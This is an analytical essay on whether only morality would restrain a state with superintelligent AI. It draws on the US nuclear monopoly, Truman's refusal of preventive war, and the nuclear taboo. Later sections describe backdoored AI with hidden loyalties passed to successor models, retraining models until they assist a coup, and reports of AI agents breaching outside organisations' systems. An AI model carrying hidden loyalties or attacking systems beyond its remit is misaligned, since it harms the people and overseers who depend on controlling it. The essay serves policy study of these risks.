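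Automated surveillance would make the policing part of governing much cheaper. It would also help with disarming, by finding hidden weapons and the people who carry them, and with keeping others out, by watching every border. An occupier that wanted to destroy the country would have little need for it. It would also do little to compel the government of a country that the dominant state had not yet occupied, because the cameras and robots would not be there. If that government refused a demand, the dominant state would have to accept the refusal, find some other threat, or pay for an invasion.

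## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. It did not use them to take over the world. Some people conclude from this that Americans can be trusted with overwhelming power, and others that the monopoly never gave the United States that much power. Which conclusion is right depends on what the United States could have done in those four years and why it didn't do it.

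### Bombs, aircraft and targets

The American government kept the size of its stockpile secret for decades. The Department of Energy (1993) then published yearly totals, and Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures.

| Year | Bombs built (Department of Energy) | Stockpile (Department of Energy) | Stockpile (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
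| 1947 | 4 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 43 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 123 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 264 | 299 | 369 |

By either count, the arsenal was tiny until 1948. It peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010).

The early bombs were also slow to prepare. They were five-ton weapons like the one that destroyed Nagasaki, and a team of about 40 specialists needed two days to assemble one. To load it, the crew lowered it into a pit, rolled the aircraft over it and winched it up. In April 1947 David Lilienthal, chairman of the new Atomic Energy Commission, told President Truman that none of the bombs in the stockpile was assembled.

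Until well into 1948 the Air Force had only about thirty bombers that could carry an atomic bomb, all in one unit in New Mexico. These B-29s couldn't fly from the United States to most Soviet cities and back, so any offensive would need bases in Britain or other countries close to the Soviet Union. In January 1949 the new head of Strategic Air Command, Curtis LeMay, ordered his crews to make a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio. None of them completed the mission as planned, and they missed their targets by an average of about two miles. The force then improved quickly, and by 1950 it had more than 200 aircraft able to deliver atomic bombs.

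The planners also knew little about what they would be bombing. Much of their information came from pre-war maps and photographs the German air force had taken during its invasion of the Soviet Union. The historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the CIA had no agents there. In 1949 it began training former Soviet citizens to parachute back in, but the Soviet authorities caught and shot almost all of them.

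### What the planners expected

A few weeks after Japan's surrender, the Army Air Forces estimated how many atomic bombs the United States would need. The study, which Norstad (1945) circulated for comment, assumed that the country must be ready to attack any other power or combination of powers, with the aim of immediately destroying the enemy's will and capacity to resist. It recommended 466 bombs and set a minimum of 123. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought these numbers excessive because each bomb would do more damage than the study allowed for. The United States did not reach even the minimum until 1949.

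By then the war plan, called Trojan, provided for dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days. In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense had asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff what such an offensive would achieve. They gave the question to two officers from each of the three services, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. The officers produced the first systematic American estimate of whether an atomic attack would decide a war with the Soviet Union.

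*Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people, cause 4 million other casualties and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. Steelmaking capacity would fall by nearly half and aviation fuel would quickly run short, but power stations would lose little more than 1% of their capacity. The Soviet Union could repair much of the damage unless further attacks followed.

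The committee thought the bombing would fail to force a surrender, leave the Soviet leaders in control, and make most of their people angrier and more willing to fight. The war against Germany had killed about 27 million Soviet citizens, ten times the committee's highest estimate of deaths from the bombing, without bringing down the government. The committee also thought the bombing would not seriously reduce the Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into western Europe and the Middle East. According to the intelligence estimate it used, Soviet forces might overrun western Europe, Italy and Scandinavia within about 90 days. Moscow had no atomic bombs, but it could have retaliated against an American attack by invading America's allies.

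All these figures assume that every bomb arrived, because the committee was told not to consider whether the bombers would get through. In a table of rougher estimates, halving the number of bombs delivered also halves the deaths, from 3 million to 1.5 million. Harmon and colleagues also assumed that half the bombs would fall within 3,000 feet of their aiming points, although LeMay's crews had been far less accurate over Ohio, even without enemy fire.

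The planners had reserved some bombs for Soviet atomic installations, but the committee found that nobody knew enough about those sites to assign any bombs to them. It also had no evidence that bombing the 70 cities would destroy a significant part of the Soviet atomic programme. In a war to preserve its monopoly, the United States could therefore have killed millions of people without delaying the Soviet bomb much, unless it went on to invade.

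The officers still thought the bomb was useful. They called the advantages of its early use "transcending" because it was the only way to do serious damage quickly, and they wanted the means to deliver as many bombs as possible. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed with the report but described its psychological predictions as informed opinion on a controversial matter. The officers had no experience of an atomic attack on a country the size of the Soviet Union.

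### The case for striking first

Several prominent people wanted the United States to use its monopoly before it ended, either through a preventive war or through an ultimatum backed by the threat of war. Groves wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the atomic weapons-making capacity of any country it did not fully trust. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the British opposition, told the American ambassador that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless Soviet forces left Berlin and eastern Germany.

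The philosopher Bertrand Russell is the most surprising name on the list, because he later led Britain's campaign for nuclear disarmament. In a private letter of September 1945 he wrote that only an American war on Russia within two years, followed by an American world empire, could save the world, but that he wouldn't dream of advocating it. But over the next three years he publicly called for something close to it. He wanted the Western countries to form an alliance for the international control of atomic energy and to threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused to join. He often said he expected the threat to be enough.

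By May 1948 Bertrand Russell was less hopeful. He told an American correspondent, Walter Marseille, that he did not think the Russians would yield without a war. Military strategists had warned him that atomic bombs could not stop the Soviet army from reaching the English Channel, so he preferred to wait until western Europe was stronger. But he thought the war would be worth fighting even if it devastated Europe. That November newspapers reported that he had told an audience at Westminster School to support an immediate attack. He replied that he had urged readiness to use force, not immediate war. In the 1950s he denied ever having supported a preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview he admitted that he had. It is fair to say that he favoured an ultimatum and was willing to see its threat carried out.

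The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to go further. In the best-known remark of the debate, he said that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today, and if they said five o'clock, he would ask why not one. The remark comes second-hand from a *Life* magazine article published just after his death in 1957, which dates it to 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its bomb. *Life* also describes him as one of the few scientists who favoured preventive war, so the quotation probably represents his views fairly. But it is weak evidence about the choice Truman faced during the monopoly, although writers often use it that way.

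### Why Truman's government refused

Truman's government seems never to have formally reviewed preventive war while it had the monopoly. It tried to use the bomb as diplomatic leverage, with little success. At a conference in London in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether his American counterpart had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and conceded little. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, Truman sent B-29s that could not carry atomic bombs to Britain as a warning. The blockade nevertheless lasted until the following May, while an airlift supplied the city.

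NSC-68, a policy paper of April 1950, gave the fullest official explanation for rejecting preventive war. It rejected the idea partly because bombing would probably not make the Soviet government give in, and Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. It also argued that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and that many people in other free countries would doubt its justice, which would make it harder to build a decent peace afterwards. That September, after the Secretary of the Navy had publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. In the same month, the Air Force suspended a general who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

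Truman had moral objections too. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he told his cabinet that he was stopping the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In July 1948 he told his advisers that the bomb killed women, children and unarmed people, so the country had to treat it differently from other weapons. He objected to starting an atomic war, and perhaps to fighting one, but in September 1948 he assured his Secretary of Defense that he would use the bomb again if he had to.

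### How long the monopoly would last

Preventive war makes sense only to a government that expects to become weaker, and American leaders thought they had plenty of time. Late in 1945 Groves told the House of Representatives that another great power would need 5 to 20 years to build a bomb. A month later he told the Senate that a country working in secret would need 15 to 20. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in April 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have the bomb "for a long time to come". In September 1948, eleven months before the Soviet test, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and most probably by mid-1953.

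Planners built policy on these guesses. Early in 1948 a government commission said that by 1 January 1953 the country should have an air force able to deal with an atomic attack, *Time* reported. After the Soviet test, Secretary of the Air Force Stuart Symington wrote that Soviet technical capacity was far greater than even the most pessimistic experts had believed, according to *Air & Space Forces Magazine*.

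Gordin finds that people with more secret information tended to make worse forecasts. Groves knew that an Anglo-American trust had bought up 97% of the world's known uranium, and he thought the ruined Soviet economy couldn't build a new industry on the scale required. Those obstacles were real, but uranium turned out to be reasonably plentiful, and Stalin could force a poor country to put the bomb first. Groves also seems not to have accounted for Soviet spying, though he knew more about it than most. Outside scientists such as Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz guessed that the Soviets would need five years from 1946, which was closer but still too long.

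Forecasters also meant different things by "five years". Some meant the time until the first Soviet test, and others meant the time until a stockpile or a bomber that could reach America. The figure sounded like a consensus, and people who had given it in 1945 were still giving it in 1947 and 1949. A leader who believed these forecasts would have seen no urgent reason to strike in 1948, so his restraint would have been partly a result of bad intelligence.

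### What the Baruch Plan offered and withheld

The American government offered to give up the monopoly, on conditions. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal wrote the original proposal in March 1946, drawing heavily on Oppenheimer's ideas. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations. Under this plan, an international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a weapon, starting with uranium mining. It would license and inspect everything else, and help all countries use atomic energy peacefully. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge.

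The United States would move last, however. It would keep its bombs and its secrets while other countries opened their territory to inspectors and gave up control of their uranium, and the plan set no date for the United States to give up its own. Baruch added a provision that no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect violators. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the Americans would still have known how to build a bomb, while the Soviet Union would have had to start again with its mines and laboratories exposed.

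Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which all countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and inspection would come later. To accept, the United States would have had to trust a closed society not to cheat. In July Truman told Baruch that the country shouldn't throw away its gun until it was sure that others couldn't arm against it. In August Congress made it illegal to share atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. A United Nations commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

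Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, say the Baruch Plan's failure was overdetermined, because the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other and had conflicting interests all over the world. They find that some of the plan's supporters were sincere, some cautious and some cynical. Influential Americans had seriously considered giving up the greatest military advantage in the world, which a government bent on conquest would have been unlikely to do. But Zaidi and Dafoe also find that the American administration had lost whatever hope it had by mid-1946, so when Baruch presented the plan, the administration no longer expected to have to carry it out.

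### Three readings

The first reading is that the monopoly was never decisive, so American restraint proves little. There is good evidence for this. In 1947 the United States had 13 bombs, about thirty aircraft to carry them and poor maps, and it couldn't have defeated the Soviet Union from the air. In 1949 its own officers didn't think ten times as many bombs would be enough. Stalin probably had some idea of this weakness, since the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had told Moscow a good deal about American production.

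But Truman did not know of this weakness at first. According to the diary of one of his press aides, he said in October 1946 that he doubted the country had more than half a dozen bombs, but that these were enough to win a war. If he believed this, he chose not to start a war he thought he could win, so the weakness can't explain his restraint.

A second interpretation is that the United States chose to keep its arsenal small. At the end of July 1945 Groves expected to have three or four bombs in September and seven in December, with faster production after that. At three a month from September 1945, the United States would have had 84 bombs by the end of 1947, and at seven a month 196, instead of the 13 it had. American factories had built almost 4,000 B-29s, and many more of them could have been converted to carry atomic bombs. The speed of the later build-up supports this view, because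 the United States added 4 bombs in 1947 and 123 in 1949.

The wartime pace might have been hard to keep up. The reactors that made plutonium were deteriorating, and in 1946 their operators shut one down to preserve it. Some of the later increase came from better designs, tested in 1948, that used less material in each bomb. Even with 196 bombs, the United States would have faced the problem that the Harmon committee identified, because the Soviet army could still have marched west. To gain control after the bombing, the United States would have had to keep millions of men in uniform. Instead, it cut its armed forces from about 12 million in 1945 to about 1.5 million two years later. When demobilization slowed in January 1946, American soldiers protested from Manila to Frankfurt, demanding to go home.

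These protests point to the third reading, that Truman's government held back because of how the public and America's allies would react. Sandboxx's *Could America have taken over the world after WWII* notes that the public did not want more fighting. American bombers also needed British airfields, so an attack depended on an allied government whose own cities were within reach of Soviet aircraft. France and Italy would have faced invasion in a war that Washington had started.

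By the definitions used here, this kind of restraint is a practical constraint, because the expected loss comes from other people. It is distinct from both incapacity and the leader's own conscience. It may still have a moral origin, if voters and allies would have objected to the attack because they thought it immoral.

Later events help to separate the readings. By 1952 the United States had 841 bombs, while the Soviet Union had a few dozen and no good way to deliver them to the United States. If lack of bombs had been the main thing stopping Truman, preventive war should have become more attractive to him, but he kept rejecting it. That counts against the first reading as a complete explanation of his motives, though Soviet retaliation against Europe was becoming more dangerous in the same years. The first reading still seems right that a war would probably not have given the United States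 control of the Soviet Union. Expected reactions and moral reluctance both discouraged Truman from trying, and the records don't show what he would have done if they had conflicted.

### Musk's inference and Mallaby's

Elon Musk gave a popular version of the optimistic view in November 2023. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he says that after the Second World War the United States "could have basically taken over the world" without losing soldiers, but instead helped to rebuild Europe and Japan, which he calls almost unprecedented. He was discussing China and the morality of great powers, not AI. A May 2026 post on X, which Huffman reproduces in *The Most Powerful Thing America Ever Did Wasn't Building the Bomb*, applies the argument to AI. The post predicts that AI will give a few people an advantage that makes the nuclear monopoly look quaint, and suggests that the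 country that rebuilt its enemies is the one to trust with it. Huffman accepts that past performance guarantees nothing but would bet on it when there is no other data.

Musk is wrong about what the United States could have done. It might have been able to coerce a small country with no powerful protector, but "taking over everything" would have included the Soviet Union, and that would have required a land war as large as the one Americans had just finished fighting. The United States deserves little credit for declining to do something it could not have done. As commenters on Huffman's page point out, rebuilding Japan and western Europe also gave the United States allies against communism, so the generous policy was also in its own interest.

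The argument still has some force. The United States could have treated its defeated enemies much more harshly, and it could have ruined many Soviet cities when no Soviet bomb could reach American ones. It did neither, and its leaders gave moral as well as practical reasons. This is mild evidence that the government of the 1940s was willing to restrain itself. It is weaker evidence about a government eighty years later, with different leaders and an advantage that might not require the cooperation of soldiers or allies.

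Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations draws the opposite lesson in the council's June 2026 recording *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*. He points out that the United States dropped atomic bombs only while it had a monopoly on them. Once other countries had the bomb, he says, using it became too risky, and nobody did. He suggests that somewhat more powerful Chinese AI might therefore even be stabilising.

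Mallaby's facts are correct, but the United States dropped both bombs within three days, at the end of a war in which its aircraft had already burned down much of Tokyo. The monopoly then lasted another four years without a third attack, which would be hard to explain if monopoly alone led to use. A Soviet bomb might not have saved Hiroshima either. In August 1945 the Soviet Union was an American ally about to attack Japan, and it would have had little reason to retaliate on Japan's behalf. There is also another explanation for American restraint after 1949. The United States refrained from using the bomb against enemies who had none, and many scholars attribute this partly to a growing aversion to nuclear weapons.

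The monopoly may have encouraged the use of the bomb in another way. The Stimson Center's *80 Years with the Bomb* argues that Truman wanted to end the war before Stalin could seize more territory and gain influence over the peace. A government with a temporary advantage may be tempted to use it while it lasts, even when its real target is a rival it isn't fighting. This supports Mallaby's worry about monopolies, but the end of a monopoly does not remove the danger. The two superpowers came close to war over Cuba in 1962, when both had nuclear weapons, although the United States had far more.

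Musk and Mallaby draw on the same case, but Musk's account begins just after Nagasaki, while Mallaby relies on what happened just before. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this period is in some ways a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how officials reasoned and made decisions rather than treating the outcome as the main evidence.

### A much larger advantage

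The monopoly shows that a state can have a revolutionary weapon for years before it has a force that could win a war with it. In 1945 only the United States had the bomb, but it still needed factories, trained crews, foreign bases and knowledge of its enemy. A state that was first to build superintelligent AI would face broadly similar delays. It might also misjudge how long its lead would last, since most American forecasters were wrong by years even though they were watching one rival attempt one well-understood task.

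The case is a much poorer guide to what would happen once those delays were over. In 1949 the United States was limited mainly in its ability to produce and deliver weapons, find targets, and control territory without an army of conscripts. Believers in AI dominance expect AI to improve all of these abilities. Zaidi and Dafoe add that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a state can reliably retaliate, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. If they are right, the limits that American planners faced could disappear one after another as a state's lead in AI grew.

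The evidence about motives also doesn't show whether conscience would restrain a dominant state. To learn that, one would want to see such a state turn down a conquest that required little sacrifice, was likely to succeed and was acceptable to its own people. Truman never had such an opportunity. The war that the Harmon committee described would have killed millions, probably lost western Europe and left the Soviet government in power, so even a government with no scruples could have had good reason to reject it.

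## Moral limits and the people through whom they work

Truman disliked the idea of killing more civilians, and he also had reason to expect that many Americans and allies would think a surprise attack wrong. The claim that only morality would restrain a state with superintelligent AI leaves open whose morality that would be. A leader may hold back because he thinks an act is wrong. His soldiers and officials may refuse to carry it out for the same reason. Voters and allied governments who think it wrong may punish him afterwards.

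Only the leader's own conscience is a moral constraint on him. Other people's consciences are practical limits he has to plan around, like a shortage of fuel, even though people would ordinarily say that morality restrains him in all these cases.

Suppose a president with no moral scruples wants to seize a neighbour's ports. The value of success to him, V, is 10, the expected cost, C, is 5, and the chance of success, p, is 0.8. Since pV is 8, which is more than C, he goes ahead. If he expects so many officers to refuse that p falls to 0.4, pV is only 4 and he holds back. He also holds back if the officers would obey but labour strikes at home and sanctions by allies would raise C to 9.

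The strong claim therefore holds only if nobody's conscience matters any more except the leaders'. Its fifth premise, that the state no longer depends on people who could refuse, must cover foreign suppliers and the hosts of military bases as well as the state's own soldiers.

A leader can try to replace a reluctant general, an option he doesn't have when fuel runs short. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him and had time to find other officers, who led his troops into the city. In August 1991 the Soviet officials who had seized power from Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, other commanders hesitated, and the coup collapsed within three days, before the plotters could find substitutes.

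Even mild reluctance can add up when an order needs many people to carry it out. If a coup needs 20 commanders and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. Real commanders watch one another, so a leader who looks certain to win will get more obedience than this, and one who looks weak may get much less.

### When machines carry out the orders

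*Liberty by Design*, an online book from 2025, calls this kind of reluctance an implicit guardrail. Companies and governments avoid some illegal acts because an employee might refuse or tell the public. Most soldiers would not fire on civilians, and any institution fails if enough of its people walk out. These protections came with the need for human labour and did not have to be written into a constitution, so automation would remove them even if no law were repealed.

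If AI replaced 15 of the 20 commanders and did whatever the leader told it, the chance that the remaining five would all obey is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%. With no human commanders left, the order would be carried out whenever the AI obeyed. Replacing office staff would also remove people who could refuse. A ruler who wants to arrest his opponents needs clerks to draw up lists, police to make the arrests and guards to hold the prisoners. Software could do much of the clerks' work long before robots could replace the police and guards.

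*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to take over a country. It describes three dangers. The most obvious is that the head of a government or company openly has the AI workforce built to obey him above the law. The second is that someone with access to an AI's training could give it a secret loyalty that tests don't reveal. If that AI then helped design its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and a government might unknowingly buy the result for its army. The third is exclusive access. A few people might keep the best systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup, develop weapons or break into military networks, while everyone who might have stopped them had only weaker AI.

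Davidson and his co-authors point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. Even a partly automated army could be dangerous, because it might give a president enough obedient units to seize the capital, and the remaining human soldiers might decide that resistance was hopeless.

Their proposed remedies would restore some of the lost refusals. Developers would train AI not to assist coups and write the same rule into government contracts, outside experts would test systems for hidden loyalties, and armed forces would buy from several suppliers so that no single group controlled all their machines. *Liberty by Design* adds that courts and legislatures should have their own AI, because human overseers could not keep up with an executive run by superintelligence. These safeguards would have to be in place before anyone could ignore them,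 and they are more promising in a country that still has independent courts.

A would-be dictator could test the obedience of AI subordinates more safely than that of human ones. Asking a general whether he would fire on a crowd would reveal the dictator's intentions. But the dictator could ask a copy of an AI system in private and, if it refused, retrain it until it agreed. Copies would also tend to give the same answer, so persuading one would amount to persuading them all. If the system refused and he could not change it, however, he would not have a more compliant copy to turn to.

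A commenter on the LessWrong page for *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a dictator would have to trust the AI to seize power for him, and could not easily use people to control it while it did so. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its agents had probably attacked another company's systems that July. Anthropic disclosed, as Anadolu Agency reported, that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. A state therefore cannot assume that it will control its AI. Officers who might disobey an unlawful order are also the most likely to notice if the machines stop following lawful ones. A leader who dismisses them makes the fifth premise true, but makes the first premise, that the state controls its AI, harder to believe.

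The leader would probably still rely on some people, because somebody has to guard the data centres and hold the authority to change the AI's instructions. A dozen such people could refuse orders much as 20 commanders could, and they might be more tempted to seize power. If the leader alone held that authority, the state would depend on nobody else, but nobody could correct his mistakes.

### Refusal by AI systems and their makers

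Some of the refusals might come from the AI systems themselves. Anthropic raises the same worry about automation in Claude's constitution, published in January 2026. It wants its model Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. The constitution covers the models Anthropic offers to the general public, and the company says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

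A trained refusal of this kind is closer to a soldier's conscience than to a leader's. Whether or not the AI feels anything, it won't carry out the leader's order, so the refusal is a practical constraint on him. The constraint lasts only until he can retrain the model or find another. A government that has a copy of the model and employs people who know how to train it could remove the refusal, perhaps quickly.

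Developers can also refuse some uses of their AI by contract, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has tested how well that works. The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic would not authorise Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In late February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, publicly ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and made the formal finding on 3 March.

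According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and forbade other contractors to use the company as a subcontractor. Anthropic told the court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It also pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months. This suggests that Claude, though supposedly dangerous, was not easy to replace at once.

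Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a different court. In August a federal court in California found that his use of one law was invalid, and that he had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. It issued a permanent injunction. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld his use of the other law by two votes to one.

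According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to fear that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer questions from researchers at an agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority held that the law did not require hostile intent, though the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought it did. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could alter its military model after delivery.

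Anthropic lost despite that concession. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even without further changes to the model by the company. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon will have a legal basis for excluding a supplier because its AI might decline an order. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not announced a decision two days later, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings before.

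After an earlier ruling in April, MeriTalk quoted the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". This position is understandable, because voters elect the president but can't vote out a software supplier, and a model that wrongly refused during a rescue could get people killed. But an army whose machines never refuse orders loses the protection that reluctant soldiers provide, and a rule that lets the president decide which refusals are legitimate gives no protection against the president.

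Anthropic's scruples made the Pentagon's plans slower and more expensive, but did not stop it from looking for other suppliers. The only company with superintelligent AI would have far more leverage, because the government could not turn to another supplier, but the government would also have far more reason to take the company over. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If other firms draw the same conclusion, fewer of them will refuse.

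Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though they worked for its competitors. Former military officers and 149 former judges filed supporting briefs too. The people who build the best AI are few and hard to replace, so for now they can restrain a government in ways most workers can't. They would lose that power once AI could do their jobs. Limits that a state writes into its own AI might also reassure its rivals, if the rivals could check them.

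### How firm is the nuclear taboo?

Nuclear weapons are the most-studied case of a possible moral limit on great powers. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation can't fully explain why the United States did not use them in Korea, Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War. In her account, protest movements, non-nuclear states and diplomacy gradually made nuclear use seem illegitimate, until American leaders came to regard it as something a civilised country doesn't do.

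In its early years the taboo was a practical constraint on some of those leaders. The minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953 record that President Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. They wanted to be free to use the weapons, but other people's moral feelings made that difficult. If Tannenwald is right, later leaders came to share those feelings.

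Leaders also had military reasons not to use nuclear weapons. A study by American scientists in 1966 found that tactical nuclear weapons would do little good against dispersed forces in Vietnam, and might lead the other side to obtain some. Researchers can't easily separate such reasons from moral ones by studying what leaders did, so they have tried experiments on the public. The idea, as Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explains, is that if people really hold a taboo, changing what would be gained or lost by breaking it should not easily change their minds.

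In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked a national sample of Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria. The United States could attack the site with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. The nuclear attack always had a 90% chance of success, while the researchers randomly varied the conventional attack's chance of success across respondents.

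| Conventional attack's chance of success | Respondents who preferred the nuclear attack |
|---|---|
| 90% | 19% |
| 70% | 39% |
| 45% | 51% |

When both attacks were equally likely to succeed, about four in five people chose conventional weapons, so they had some aversion to nuclear ones. But when the conventional attack's chances were halved, a majority chose nuclear weapons. Press and colleagues concluded that the aversion was weak and that people's preferences depended mainly on military usefulness. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011), a blog post about an early draft of the study, notes that most of those who stuck with conventional weapons worried about setting a dangerous precedent. That objection is practical, because it concerns what other countries might do later, and a state that expected to remain dominant forever would have less reason to share it.

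*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, a 2017 study by Sagan and Valentino, tested a choice closer to the one Truman faced. Nationally representative groups of Americans read mock Associated Press articles about a war with Iran, according to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*. In the story, an Iranian attack kills 2,403 American servicemen, the toll at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, but the invasion stalls. The president can order a march on Tehran, which would kill an estimated 20,000 more American soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrendering.

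About 56% of respondents preferred a nuclear strike on Mashhad to the march when the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% did when it would kill two million. Nearly 60% said they would approve of the deadlier strike if the president ordered it. About two-thirds preferred bombing to the march when conventional weapons would kill 100,000. Most respondents therefore seem to have cared somewhat about which weapon their country used, but surprisingly little about whether it killed twenty times as many foreigners.

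These results give little reason to rely on voters to restrain a dominant state abroad. A president who won the war and brought the soldiers home might expect approval rather than anger. But part of the result may not apply to a state with superintelligent AI. The main argument for bombing Mashhad was that it would save 20,000 Americans. If robots fought in place of soldiers, the same voters would have much less reason to accept civilian deaths.

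Critics also doubt that the surveys measure the restraints that matter. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that invented scenarios leave out real political stakes, and they based their own experiment on Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, published in International Organization, argues that this body of research has theoretical flaws that make it harder to explain why states do not use nuclear weapons. Nuclear decisions also rest with leaders. A writer at Lawyers, Guns & Money observed in 2011 that almost nobody in Washington from either party was seriously proposing a nuclear attack on Iran, whereas fifty years earlier some policymakers had considered preventive nuclear war a good option.

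Public attitudes can also move the other way. In a later experiment, Americans who read vivid descriptions of what a nuclear attack does to people were less supportive of one, for both moral and self-interested reasons, according to World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*. Respondents with military experience approved of conventional strikes more than others did, but approved of nuclear strikes less. If serving officers feel the same, a president who replaced them with machines would lose advisers who are more reluctant than voters to use nuclear weapons.

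### If only conscience were left

Philosophers have long argued about how people would behave if nobody could stop them. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of the ring of Gyges, which makes the Lydian shepherd who finds it invisible. The shepherd seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon suggests that a just man with the ring would behave no better than an unjust one, because people accept justice only as a compromise between doing wrong without punishment and suffering it without redress.

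Glaucon doesn't believe this himself and wants Socrates to refute it. Socrates spends much of the dialogue trying to, arguing that injustice disorders the soul and that a tyrant is the slave of his own appetites, so a just person is better off with or without the ring. If he is right, a wise ruler has a good reason to stay just. But Glaucon also predicted what people would do, and a proof that tyranny is bad for tyrants does not refute that prediction, since people often do what is bad for them. The ring also gives the shepherd less than the fifth premise would give a state. He could escape punishment, but he still needed the queen's help, and she could have warned her husband.

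Thucydides describes states behaving much as Glaucon expected. In 416 BC Athens sent about 3,000 soldiers to Melos, a small island that wanted to stay neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta. In the Melian dialogue, the Athenian envoys said that justice is at issue only between equals in power, and that otherwise the strong do what they can and the weak put up with it. The Melians replied that Athens had an interest in preserving fair treatment, because it might one day be at someone else's mercy. They added that attacking a neutral would turn other neutrals into enemies. The envoys were more afraid that Athens's subjects would mistake mercy for weakness. After a siege, the Athenians killed the men of Melos and enslaved the women and children. Athens was a democracy, and Thucydides mentions no protest from its citizens.

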